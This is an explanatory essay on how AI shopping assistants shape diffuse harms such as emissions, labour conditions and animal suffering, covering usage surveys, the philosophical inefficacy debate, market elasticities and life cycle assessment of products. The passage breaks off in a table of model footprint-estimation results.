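# How AI assistants weigh the diffuse harms of everyday purchases and choices

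## What a diffuse harm is and how an assistant's advice affects it

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the choice that caused it, and that the price does not reflect. When a dyeworks empties its vats into a river, the fishermen downstream catch less, and neither the dyeworks nor its customers pay for the lost catch. Externalities can also be benefits, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door for free. A diffuse harm is a negative externality spread over many victims. Each choice adds very little to it, and nobody can trace a particular victim to a particular buyer.

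Whether a harm counts as diffuse depends on whose choice we are considering. When a dyeworks ruins fishermen's catch, the harm is diffuse for someone who buys one of the hundreds of thousands of shirts dyed there, but not for the owner, because the fishermen know which dyeworks is responsible. Shoppers are nearly always in the shirt buyer's position, and more and more of them take advice from an AI assistant, a language model (such as the one behind ChatGPT) that answers requests in ordinary language.

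Diffuse harms differ from the harms that much of the safety work on assistants addresses, because nobody is in a position to object to them. The user means no ill, gets what they asked for and may be delighted with it, while the victims never learn that the conversation took place. With other kinds of harm, somebody can object. If an assistant recommends a charger that overheats, the user can ask for a refund. If it helps a tenant write false accusations against a named landlord, the landlord can sue. If someone who wants to rob a bank asks for help breaking into the bank's computers, the developer can train the model to refuse. Refusal, the usual response to misuse, would be absurd for diffuse harms, since hardly anyone thinks an assistant should decline to recommend laptops.

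### A laptop, a T-shirt and a bullfight ticket

Suppose a student asks an assistant to recommend a laptop. Mining the metals, etching the chips, and assembling, shipping and charging the laptop all use fuel or electricity. The resulting greenhouse gases warm the climate, and people around the world, many of them not yet born, lose crops, homes or health to heat and floods. The laptop's price covers the metals, wages and electricity that go into making it, but it covers the climate damage only where a government along the supply chain charges for emissions, and only some governments do. Life cycle assessment, a standard method for adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, can at least estimate the emissions.

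Making a cotton T-shirt causes emissions too, from fertiliser, mills and dyeing, but it can also harm workers. Some of the people who pick cotton, run spinning machines and sew seams do so for very low pay, in unsafe buildings or under coercion. A seamstress is not a party to the shopper's purchase, which is the choice at issue, even if she agreed to her low wage, and workers who are forced have not freely agreed to theirs. Bad conditions lower the price of a shirt, so someone who sorts T-shirts from the cheapest upwards may be sorting partly by how little the workers earned. The price tag doesn't show whether a shirt is cheap for that reason or because the factory is efficient.

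Another example is a tourist's ticket to a bullfight in Spain, which researchers have used in an experiment with travel-booking agents. Matadors usually kill six bulls in an afternoon at a Spanish bullfight. The ticket price covers breeding the bulls, the arena and the matadors' fees, but not the bulls' pain, because nobody has to pay for it. This case fits the definition less neatly than the others because each event has few victims and the whole audience can see them. Still, the fight goes ahead whether or not one more seat sells, so nobody can trace a bull's death to a single ticket, even though ticket sales over a season keep the fights going.

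These harms are hard to weigh for different reasons. Making a laptop clearly causes emissions, but the amount is uncertain. It can be hard to find out which factory sewed a T-shirt, and harder still to learn how that factory treats its staff. The harm at a bullfight is easy to see, but there is no agreed unit for comparing it with the value of an event that some spectators regard as part of their heritage.

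### How developers build an assistant

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The result is fluent but has no particular tendency to be helpful, so they train it further on examples of good answers. They then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters, who may be people or a model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers train a separate model to predict those picks and adjust the assistant until that model scores its answers highly. What an assistant mentions or leaves out therefore depends a good deal on what raters liked. A company that builds a service on the finished model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and the user normally does not see. A retailer might use one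 to limit the assistant to items in stock. When neither the system prompt nor the user mentions emissions, workers or animals, how the assistant handles them depends on its training and any product information it looks up.

### Where the advice changes the outcome

An assistant affects the outcome through which options it lists, how it ranks them, what it says about them, and what it buys when it acts alone.

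Much of an assistant's influence on a purchase comes from which products it lists, and this often goes unnoticed. A request for a student laptop under 800 euros has hundreds of possible answers, of which an assistant might name four. If none of the four is refurbished, the student will probably never consider a refurbished machine, even if they wouldn't have minded owning one. Zac and Gal, who study AI shopping advice, found that chatbots consistently drew shoppers towards established brands, which are often more expensive, whereas Amazon's own search tends to favour best sellers. In large simulations, a small number of established brands dominated the chatbots' top places.

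Ranking products involves trade-offs, even when they are unstated. An assistant that orders laptops by price, battery life and screen quality has in effect given their emissions no weight. That choice may be defensible, but the user sees only the resulting order.

How an assistant describes each option matters too. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. A control group used ordinary online search. The others got help from ChatGPT, from Google's Gemini, or from a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget, as a retailer could do through a system prompt. People with a chatbot spent more than the control group, and those with the steering version spent over a euro more on average, roughly 7% of the budget. The products they bought had no better user ratings,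 though ratings are a crude gauge of quality. People with a chatbot spent more even though they reported less trust and found the task harder than the control group did.

In one of the conversations, a chatbot urged a person looking for a black T-shirt to pay a little extra for one that would last, adding, "Trust me, it might save you in the long run!" The experiment measured spending, not emissions or working conditions. But a shirt that lasts longer spreads its emissions over more wearings, so this kind of sales pitch can reduce a diffuse harm without mentioning it if the claim is true, or add to it if the shirt is only more expensive. What an assistant leaves out also has an effect, since someone told only that a shirt is soft, cheap and well reviewed learns nothing about who sewed it.

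An assistant that also acts, by booking or buying, is called an agent. According to *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026), Meta's Muse can already search for goods and prepare a purchase for the user's approval, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets eligible users pay through an agent. Google's AI Mode has booked restaurant tables for Americans since November 2025, according to *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026). A shopper who delegates may see only the one option the software picked, and not how the options were listed, ranked and described. For example, a tourist who books by hand might balk at the word "bullfight" on the checkout page, but if they tell an agent to book the top-rated local event, they won't see that word before the booking is made unless the agent stops to ask.

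### How many people shop this way

Some of the best recent figures on AI use come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), an independent survey of 5,119 adults chosen to represent the US adult population. In February 2026, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them every day. About 60% read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. The uses Pew reported do not include shopping.

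An independent AP-NORC poll covered by Newsday in 2025 found that about a quarter of Americans used AI to shop. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task. Use has probably grown between the two, but the difference doesn't measure that growth because the second figure counts anyone who has used AI for shopping even once.

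People's stated plans suggest the opposite. In a Bank of America survey that Sataua reported in November 2026, 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, up from 49% a year earlier, and only 17% planned to compare prices or deals with it. KPRC AM 950's *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (2026) reports a similar YouGov figure from October, with 34% of holiday shoppers planning to use AI for Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Gifts may be a special case, since 37% of the people avoiding AI in the Bank of America survey said it takes away the personal side of giving.

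Yet Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that clicks from AI services to American retail sites were up 91% on the year before, and that these visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits. Adobe sells software to retailers, and it does not give this traffic's share of the total. Both trends could be real if a minority of shoppers now uses assistants heavily, or if people who click through from an AI summary do not think of that as using AI. Electronics and clothing, which include the laptop and the T-shirt, were the day's two largest categories, at $4.2 billion and $2.9 billion.

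Far fewer people let an assistant buy for them. In 2025 YouGov found that about 65% trusted AI to compare prices and 14% trusted it to place orders. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, surveyed 322 American consumers in January 2026 and found that no more than 11% would let AI make the purchase decision in any category, even household supplies, though 28% would let it narrow the choice of personal electronics. The sample is small, but larger surveys have produced similar numbers. In a June 2026 survey of 7,675 adults described by Rijo, 8% used AI agents for any purpose and 11% would let AI buy their groceries. The survey's publisher, a public relations firm that helps brands appear in AI answers, had no obvious reason to understate the numbers.

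One survey had a very different result. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that 69% of Americans surveyed by the marketing agency Croud would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction. The surveys are probably too unlike each other to show that their questions differ more than the people who answered them, but part of the gap arises because a person can happily let software reorder their usual detergent and still refuse to let it choose the detergent.

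For now, assistants affect purchases mainly through what they list, rank and describe, and a person still places the order. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents over the Black Friday weekend of 2026. That is about one dollar for every 2,000 of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same days of 2025. Agent orders are growing very fast from this small base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many on the company's network of merchants as in the previous year's peak season.

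The effects of an assistant's advice can add up across many users, even when the assistant buys nothing itself. Suppose a million people ask the same assistant for a laptop, and a change in its ranking moves one in twenty of them to a machine with a footprint 50 kilograms of CO2 smaller. Those 50,000 purchases would save 2,500 tonnes of CO2. This total is right only if each purchase changes how much the factories make, and some philosophers deny that one shopper's choice changes anything. Does a single purchase make a difference? If it does, can an assistant estimate a laptop's footprint well enough to compare it with another's? Can anyone trace a T-shirt or a meal back to the workers, land and animals behind it? How much weight do assistants already give to such harms when nobody mentions them? Could raters, who see only the assistant's answer, train a model to attend to people and animals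 they never see? What do users want to be told, and do they act on it? When should an assistant bring up a harm unasked, or let it change what it buys?

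## Whether a single purchase makes a difference

In philosophy, the inefficacy objection is the argument that one shopper's choice changes nothing, so its consequences give no reason against it. The objection is most awkward for consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results. They want to condemn buying a factory-farmed chicken because of how chickens suffer, but they can't if the purchase doesn't change how many chickens are raised.

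Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, considered someone who takes a petrol-hungry SUV out on a Sunday just for fun. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any future flood, since the flood would come without it and one car's exhaust is not enough to cause one. According to the Blog of the APA's *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2016), the argument assumes that an act is responsible for a harm only if it is both necessary and sufficient for it. Few causes would pass that test, since even a dropped match needs dry wood to start a forest fire. The premise that matters is therefore that the flood would come anyway. Sinnott-Armstrong examined the candidate moral principles and found none that gives individuals a duty to cut their emissions, but allowed that it is morally better not to waste petrol and that people who regularly waste it should perhaps feel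 ashamed.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gives a version for food. It grants everything that the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer believes about animal suffering, and runs roughly as follows:

1. If buying a chicken is wrong because of its effect on welfare, the purchase must make things worse in expectation.
2. Between the shopper and the farm stand a shop, a wholesaler and a processor, and each has some slack that absorbs small changes in sales.
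3. So one purchase has almost no expected effect on how many chickens farms raise.
4. The shopper enjoys the meal.
5. So buying the chicken makes things slightly better in expectation, even if a chicken's suffering matters far more than the pleasure of eating it.

The expected effect of a choice is the size of each possible result multiplied by its probability, summed over all the results. Nearly all the dispute is about whether the slack in step 2 makes the expected effect as small as stated in step 3.

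### Ordering chickens 25 at a time

Singer answered an early form of the objection in 1980, in a passage that Budolfson quotes. He granted that farms can't respond to every customer, but argued that there must be some number of vegetarians at which one fewer chicken farm stays open. If one vegetarian in 10,000 causes that change and saves 100,000 birds, a utilitarian should value a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so as highly as saving ten birds for certain. Singer didn't know the true numbers and thought they didn't matter.

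*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) works out the reply in detail. A butcher receives chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate whenever 25 have sold. Shoppers don't know how many have sold since the last order, so each chicken they buy has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken ordered. The crate size cancels out, so the result would be the same with crates of 50 or 144.

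Kagan corrects this story. Suppose the butcher sells 67 chickens today and orders two crates. Even the shopper who bought the 50th chicken made no difference, because if they had stayed at home, somebody else would have bought the 50th. But if the butcher sells exactly 75, every purchase made a difference, since one fewer would have meant no third crate. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. For a shopper who knows nothing about the total, the chance of that is 1 in 25, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

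The calculation depends on the shopper not knowing how many other people will buy a chicken. Kagan imagines a lobby group phoning a shopper to prove that exactly 66 others will buy one today. This shopper knows that their own purchase will change nothing, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to it. Much of the later argument is about how close real shoppers come to having this kind of information.

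### Buffers and waste

Budolfson thinks the expected effect of a single purchase can be very close to zero. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and lets a neighbour have the rest for almost nothing to burn in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month, which is 5,000 more than usual. For the expected effect of a purchase to be one T-shirt, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of pushing sales past 18,000. Given Richard's sales record, the chance is far smaller than that, so the expected effect is close to zero.

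Real supply chains have buffers too. Supermarkets sell some of their out-of-date meat for dog food. According to Budolfson, many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, and when conditions worsen they feed the herd less rather than shrink it, so a one-cent change in the price of cattle would hardly affect how many they breed. Julia Nefsky argued similarly in a 2011 reply to Kagan that a factory farm probably produces as much as it has room for, and that if one butcher orders fewer chickens, the distributor may look for another client.

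Budolfson is right that the expected effect of one purchase need not equal the average effect of all of them. His critics accept this, and deny only that ordinary shoppers are in the position of Richard's customers. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, points out that buffers space thresholds further apart rather than removing them, and that a threshold that is harder to reach generally has a larger effect when reached. A shopper would have to know where the thresholds are and how many other people will buy to know that a purchase is nowhere near a threshold. The T-shirt example includes both facts, but even industry experts don't know them for chicken.

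Hedden grants that Budolfson could still be right if a producer sets up its buffers so that demand never gets near a threshold. This is plausible for one man in a basement, but much less so for thousands of competing farms. A bullfight is probably closer to the basement case, at least until the organiser plans the next season, because it goes ahead whether or not one more seat sells.

*Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), by the economist McMullen and the philosopher Halteman, examines what the buffers are. Some, like a warehouse of eggs, have to run down before anyone restocks, so they work like very large crates. Others, such as routine spoilage, stay the same whatever people buy, so a shopper can't infer anything from them about the next order. Some ranchers never change their herds, but those already close to giving up matter more, because a competitive industry nearly always has a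 farm that can't absorb even a small fall in price, though most can.

They also estimate the size of the threshold. A large American grower raises about 329,000 chickens a year, or roughly 900 a day, and the smallest change a distributor can make may be to deliver the next flock a day late. A purchase would then have about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds. The figure of 900 birds comes from industry data, but the 1 in 900 chance assumes the equality that Budolfson disputes. Their comparison with voting is more persuasive. A vote for a losing candidate has no effect after the election, whereas a chicken left unsold today is still in stock when the shop next decides how many to order.

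### How far output falls when people buy less

Economists start with how the whole market responds. When some people stop buying chicken, the price drops a little, so farms produce less and other people buy more. Two elasticities determine how the drop in demand divides between these responses. The supply elasticity, e_s, is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, e_d, is the percentage change in purchases for the same price rise, and it is negative because people buy less when the price goes up.

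Suppose shoppers withdraw 1% of demand and the price falls by p percent. Output falls by e_s × p, and other buyers take up |e_d| × p of what the first group no longer buys. These two have to add up to the missing 1%, so p = 1 / (e_s + |e_d|), and for each unit of demand withdrawn output falls by

e_s / (e_s + |e_d|).

With e_s = 1 and e_d = −0.5, the result is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If some people give up 100 chickens, farms raise 67 fewer and other people eat 33 more. If farms could not change their output at all, e_s would be zero and giving up chicken would only make it cheaper for everyone else. If farms can enter and leave the business freely, e_s is very large and the result approaches one. McMullen and Halteman expect a result close to one for chicken in the long run, which they estimate at six months to a year.

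The formula counts units, but a shopper does not always want fewer produced. Raising fewer chickens means less suffering, but if factories sew fewer T-shirts, a seamstress may lose a job she preferred to her other options. For harms to workers, which factory gets the order matters more than how many shirts people buy.

Elasticities describe large changes in demand, so someone could accept them and still say that one purchase does nothing. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) tries to answer this objection. It starts from a published estimate of 0.76 for American chicken, which means that if people across the country bought a million more chickens in a week, farms would raise about 760,000 more. Expected effects add up, so the expected effects of the million purchases, taken one after another, must total 760,000, an average of 0.76 each. If the first purchase had almost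 no expected effect, some later ones would need a much larger one. But a million extra chickens is fewer than three per supermarket, and an average supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week. It would be strange if the effect of buying a chicken in one shop depended heavily on whether that shop sold three more, or on what shops in other states were selling.

Isaacs and colleagues have another argument, which works even if production moves in large, uneven jumps. Suppose a shopper is 95% sure that Americans will eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens this year, which is more precise than most people could manage. The shopper still has no idea where the nearest jump is. Averaged over all the places the jumps might be, the expected effect of one purchase is at least 0.68 chickens. Isaacs and colleagues claim only that the true figure is not thousands of times smaller,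 and they don't want readers to take 0.68 literally.

The same reasoning answers the objection that one shopper's signal gets lost on its way up the supply chain. If nine out of ten order changes never reached the wholesaler, a million purchases would also lose nine-tenths of their effect, and market data show that they don't. Isaacs and colleagues also applied their method to an imaginary chain of chicken-sandwich shops, which the philosopher Andrew Chignell designed to be insensitive to customers and whose monthly order had not changed in ten years. They still calculated more than 0.08 chickens raised per chicken bought. That may be enough for a consequentialist to object to the purchase, since Hedden notes that an expected effect of 0.01 would suffice if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens.

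I do not think Budolfson's argument survives this for goods that many competing producers sell to millions of people.

### Harms too small to notice

Laptops raise a further problem. Even if buying one fewer laptop means that factories make 0.67 fewer, the emissions saved are a drop in the bucket, as Vance (2025) puts the worry in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*. Hatching one fewer chicken spares a whole animal, but 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide may be too little to hurt anybody.

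Kagan discusses a case of this kind in which a thousand people each control a switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current too slightly for the victim to feel the change, yet all thousand together cause agony. Kagan argues that the case is impossible. The victim would say that nothing hurts with no switches on and would say the opposite with all thousand on, so the answer must change at some switch. According to Hedden, Nefsky objected that this merely dismisses the sorites paradox, the puzzle about which grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap. Hedden avoids the puzzle by asking how much it hurts rather than whether it hurts. If every step were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be as painful as the first. So at least some of the switches make the pain worse, even if the victim can't tell which. Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*,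 likewise holds that either many contributions each do a very small amount of harm or a few trigger a lot of it.

In *Against Denialism*, Broome (2019) judges emissions by their expected effects. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a Sunday drive will change where typhoons form a few decades from now. The drive will therefore cause some deaths and prevent others, and nobody can know which. But adding carbon does harm on average, and economists estimate the average damage from one more tonne as the social cost of carbon. In *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, Broome (2024) estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of about half a year if the response to climate change is moderately strong, and by six or seven years if it is very weak.

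*Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (Bakshi 2023) argues that Broome's argument proves too much. Breathing out also releases carbon dioxide, so Broome would have to tell people to skip a breath whenever they can. Staying at home changes the weather too, so on Broome's reasoning people do expected harm whether they drive or not. Neither point seems decisive to me. The unpredictable effects on typhoons are about as likely to be good as bad whether people drive or stay at home, so they roughly cancel, leaving the extra warming from the petrol. A breath returns carbon that plants recently took out of the air, so it adds almost nothing. Bakshi denies that Broome can use this reply, because for Broome only expected harm counts. But an act that adds almost no carbon on balance does almost no expected harm through warming.

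### Complicity and fair shares

Some philosophers avoid resting the case on probabilities. Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, whether or not their part changed the outcome. On this view, one bomber crew among hundreds shares the blame for burning a city that would have burned without it. The main difficulty is that the crew knew about the raid and meant to join it, whereas someone buying a black T-shirt shares no plan with the spinning mill. McMullen and Halteman describe a version by Adrienne Martin that requires no shared plan, because it holds buyers responsible as members of a group whose function is to signal demand. This version still needs an explanation of why belonging to that group is wrong if leaving it would help no one. Budolfson adds that if one purchase doesn't affect a farm's revenue, the shopper isn't even supporting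 the farm, though this reply is no stronger than the inefficacy objection.

Another approach appeals to fairness. A bus runs whether or not one passenger pays, but a fare dodger takes advantage of everyone who does. Barrett and Raskoff (2023), in *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, turn to free riding because they find attempts to show that individual vegans have an effect "unsuccessful or at best inconclusive". But passengers owe their fares to each other, while most shoppers make no sacrifice for chickens or the climate, so it is unclear whom a meat eater is cheating. Any complaint would also belong to the vegans, not the chickens.

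Schwarz (2025), in *The Inefficacy Objection and New Ethical Veganism*, suggests that replies to the objection may do better at showing that being vegan is morally good than at showing that it is obligatory. Sinnott-Armstrong conceded something similar about driving. If a student is choosing between two laptops that suit them equally well, the fact that one is the morally better choice is enough reason to pick it.

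### One rule for a million users

The developer of an assistant can influence far more purchases than any one shopper can. If 10% of the million people asking for a laptop in the earlier example followed the greener suggestion, and each saved 50 kilograms of CO2, the total saving would be 5,000 tonnes. If only 1% followed it, the total would be 500 tonnes. The developer can cause this with a single change to how the assistant ranks laptops, and buffers that absorb one customer's change of mind will not absorb 100,000. Even Richard would respond to a much smaller change. If an assistant sent him 4,000 extra customers in a month when he would otherwise have sold 15,000 T-shirts, he would print 5,000 more the next month.

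In *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable*, Chappell (2020) asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to have more effect than the buffers can absorb. If 100,000 would be enough, the developer has a strong reason to act. If it would take far more, the change is pointless for the developer too, and the buffers give everyone a reason to put their effort elsewhere.

The actual saving would be less than 5,000 tonnes. If the elasticities for both kinds of laptop were those in the example above, factories would make only 67 fewer ordinary laptops and 67 more greener ones for every 100 buyers who switched, and the saving would be about 3,300 tonnes. The 10% must also leave out anyone who would have bought the greener laptop anyway, because an assistant saves nothing by recommending it to them. Kagan describes a similar mistake, which is to simply credit each person with a share of a joint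 result. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, crediting each with five lives would justify the fifth in joining in rather than saving somebody else who was about to die.

A million other conversations change very little for the user. The other 99,999 buyers will do whatever they were going to do, and one student's expected saving is still about 33 kilograms if Isaacs and colleagues are right, or close to nothing if Budolfson is. But the total is some evidence about the effect of a single purchase, because the expected effects of 100,000 purchases have to add up to the developer's 3,300 tonnes, so they can't all be close to zero.

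The assistant's case depends on whether we evaluate a single answer or the rule behind it. A single answer reaches one student, who has a 10% chance of following it, so its expected saving is 5 kilograms before any market response. That answer doesn't cause the answers in other conversations, so someone who accepts the inefficacy objection for the student should accept it here too. But the model would give much the same answer to anyone who asked the same question, and its developer trains it to follow general patterns rather than to give one particular reply. It therefore makes more sense to evaluate the rule, for which the relevant figure is the one in thousands of tonnes. Whether an assistant should bring up emissions unasked is a separate question, because a rule of doing so could also annoy a million people.

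The rule can still save less than it seems to. For example, the supply of refurbished laptops depends on how many old laptops people hand in, which may respond very little to price. If e_s is close to zero, suggesting a refurbished laptop as the greener option would mostly raise their price, and someone else who wanted one would buy a new laptop instead.

People may also spend the money they save on other things that cause emissions, which is called rebound spending. Suppose the greener laptop is 100 euros cheaper and the buyer's other spending causes 0.2 kilograms of CO2 per euro, a figure chosen only for illustration. Spending the 100 euros then adds back 20 of the 50 kilograms saved. Across 100,000 buyers, that is 2,000 tonnes, which reduces the original saving from 5,000 tonnes to 3,000, or the saving after the market response from 3,300 tonnes to about 1,300. If the greener laptop costs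 100 euros more, buyers have less to spend on other things, so emissions fall further. Zac and Gal's shoppers spent more when a chatbot helped them, so it isn't safe to assume that shoppers who get such help will save money.

Rebound seems to matter much less for animals than for the climate. McMullen and Halteman traced 100 dollars spent on a phone bill through the wages it pays and estimated that it adds about 1.6 cents to spending on meat and eggs. With the least favourable figures they could find, the estimate was still only 3.45 dollars. So someone who skips 100 dollars' worth of chicken and spends the money on almost anything other than animal products sends very little of it back to the farms. Emissions are harder to avoid because almost everything people buy takes energy to make. A student who puts the 100 euros towards a flight could easily cancel out the emissions saved on the laptop.

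## Estimating a product's environmental footprint

The laptop example assumed that somebody knew one machine's footprint was 50 kilograms smaller than another's, but few shoppers could find that out. Google Flights shows whether an itinerary's emissions are above or below average, but Milne (2026) points out that laptop shoppers are unlikely to find a similar comparison. Most of the available information comes from life cycle assessment (LCA), and collecting the data for one electronic device can take experts weeks or months. An assistant can look for a published assessment, imitate the method, or guess a total from what it has learned about similar products.

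### The four phases of an assessment

Pålsson and Riise's *Phases in an LCA study* lists the phases of a life cycle assessment under the international standard ISO 14040. Analysts first define the goal and scope, deciding what they want to know and which processes to include. In the next phase, inventory analysis, they count the materials and energy that go into each process and the products, pollution and waste that come out.

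Impact assessment converts those quantities into effects on the environment. To put different greenhouse gases on one scale, for example, Amazon's *Carbon Methodology* counts a kilogram of methane as 28 kilograms of carbon dioxide, because methane traps 28 times as much heat over a century. The result is in kilograms of CO2 equivalent, or CO2e. In the last phase, interpretation, the analysts work out which inputs the result depends on and how much it would change under different assumptions.

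A full LCA can also cover water use, toxic pollution and other effects that a product carbon footprint leaves out. *Towards Green AI* (2024) describes carbon footprinting as a subset of LCA. The difference matters for cotton, which often needs a lot of water and pesticide. Producing a cotton shirt with a small carbon footprint may still have helped dry up a river.

### A T-shirt worked through

Analysts rarely measure everything themselves. *Flamingo* (2023) gives the example of an LCA of a cotton T-shirt, which might rely on earlier LCAs of cotton production and truck transport. Such studies supply emission factors, such as the emissions per kilogram of cotton or per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The analyst multiplies each amount in the inventory by its emission factor and adds up the results.

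The table does this for a 150-gram T-shirt that its owner wears, washes and tumble-dries 50 times. The inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Stage | Amount | Emission factor (kg CO2e) | Emissions (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cotton | 0.2 kg | 2.5 per kg | 0.50 |
| Electricity for spinning, knitting and sewing | 2 kWh | 0.6 per kWh | 1.20 |
| Heat for dyeing | 10 MJ | 0.1 per MJ | 1.00 |
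| Shipping | 4 tonne-km | 0.01 per tonne-km | 0.04 |
| Washing and drying | 5 kWh | 0.3 per kWh | 1.50 |
| Disposal | 0.15 kg | 0.4 per kg | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 4.30 |

Shipping accounts for about 1% of the total, though many shoppers would think of it first. If tumble-drying takes 3.5 of the 5 kilowatt-hours in the laundry row, air-drying the shirt saves 1.05 kilograms of emissions, 26 times as much as shipping produces.

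The total depends on the system boundary, which defines the processes that the assessment counts. An assessment that stops at the factory gate gives 2.7 kilograms for this shirt, and one that continues to the end of the shirt's life gives 4.3. Both figures are correct, but a shopper who compares one brand's factory-gate figure with another brand's lifetime figure can't reliably tell which shirt has the larger footprint.

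The footprint also depends on the functional unit, the amount of use for which the analyst reports emissions. The shirt's footprint is 4.3 kilograms in total, or 86 grams for each of its 50 wears. A sturdier shirt might cause the same emissions to make but last for 100 wears. Its total would be higher, at 5.8 kilograms, because its owner would wash it more often, but its footprint per wear would fall to 58 grams. An assistant that ranked the two by emissions per shirt would recommend the one that wears out sooner.

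Allocation means dividing emissions between products that come from the same process. A cotton field yields seed as well as fibre, and mills press the seed for oil. Suppose growing enough cotton for 1 kilogram of fibre emits 3 kilograms of CO2e and also yields 1.5 kilograms of seed. If five-sixths of the farm's income comes from the fibre, dividing by value assigns the fibre 2.5 kilograms of CO2e, the factor in the table. Dividing by weight assigns it only 1.2 kilograms, and the shirt's total drops to 4.04 kilograms. According to *LCA Methodology*, an introductory guide, the ISO standards recommend avoiding allocation where possible. An analyst can assess the fibre and the oil together, or subtract the emissions of whatever other oil the cottonseed oil replaces. They should divide by weight, energy content or value only when neither method works.

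All of these figures are attributional, meaning they assign the T-shirt a share of the emissions that already occur. Consequential LCA instead estimates how total emissions would change if somebody bought one more T-shirt. The mill's electricity might emit 0.6 kilograms per kilowatt-hour on average, but 1.0 for the extra electricity if the power company meets extra demand by burning more coal. That would raise the shirt's total from 4.3 to 5.1. A consequential study would also account for the market response, so if factories sew only 0.67 more shirts for each one bought, it would count only 67% of the emissions from manufacturing a shirt.

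The expected effect of a purchase is a consequential quantity, but the footprints that companies publish are nearly always attributional. An assistant is therefore mistaken if it presents the footprint on a product page as the emissions the purchase will add. The mistake is tolerable in a rough comparison between a steak and a bean stew. It is more serious for a refurbished laptop, which may have a very small attributional footprint even if buying it mostly pushes someone else to buy a new one.

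### Why experts disagree

Competent analysts can get very different answers to the same question. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji et al., 2025) cites a review in which estimates for bioenergy ranged from −56 to 163 grams of CO2e per megajoule, depending on system boundaries and assumptions about soil. Petrol emits roughly 90 grams per megajoule. Bioenergy might therefore remove carbon from the air or be nearly twice as bad as petrol, and an assistant that had read only one of the studies could give either answer with a citation, depending on which study it was.

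Much of the variation in estimates of a food's footprint reflects real differences between farms, so better methods would not remove it. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek showed in 2018 that the footprint of the same food varies widely from one producer to another. An assistant suggesting a beef recipe usually doesn't know which farm the beef came from, so an average is the best it can do.

Analysts also differ in how they pick emission factors. In *Sustainability assessment using multimodal AI agents*, Zhang, Schulz and Iyer (2025) hid the entries for certain raw materials in a life-cycle assessment database and asked nine experts to choose the closest remaining match, using search engines and language models. The experts chose materials with sensibly similar descriptions, but the emission factors were often badly wrong. For extruded polystyrene, which has a factor of 10.5 kilograms of CO2e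 per kilogram, many picked general-purpose polystyrene, which has a factor of 3.75 because it skips a stage of processing. The experts' average error was 144%, compared with 24% for a program that estimated the missing factors from properties such as melting point.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that expert assessments of electronics usually have a margin of error between 20% and a factor of three, and note that no footprint has an unambiguously true value. The tests of AI models below mostly score the models' estimates against companies' official declarations, which are the best benchmark available. But an estimate can differ from a declaration because the company made an unusual choice about what to include in the footprint.

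### Telling a laptop from a T-shirt

An assistant's easiest task is to judge whether one kind of product has a much larger footprint than another. In *Eco-Amazon*, Spillo, De Filippo and colleagues (2026) collected 159 products with official footprint declarations and had two small, fast models from 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimate each product's footprint from its description. The models were prompted to use the manufacturer's official figure if there was one, and otherwise to make an estimate in line with ISO 14040 and similar standards.

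Spillo and colleagues measured the average error in kilograms and two kinds of ranking score. One is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same products and normally runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). They rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so an ordering unrelated to the truth scores 0.5, which makes middling results look better than they are. Doubling the published score and subtracting one restores the usual scale.

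| Category | Model | Average error (kg CO2e) | Published rank score | Usual rank correlation | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics (63 products) | o3-mini | 48.1 | 0.963 | 0.93 | 0.848 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.1 | 0.964 | 0.93 | 0.871 |
| Home and kitchen (44) | o3-mini | 102.9 | 0.919 | 0.84 | 0.978 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 153.2 | 0.939 | 0.88 | 0.988 |
| Clothing (52) | o3-mini | 7.6 | 0.756 | 0.51 | 0.942 |
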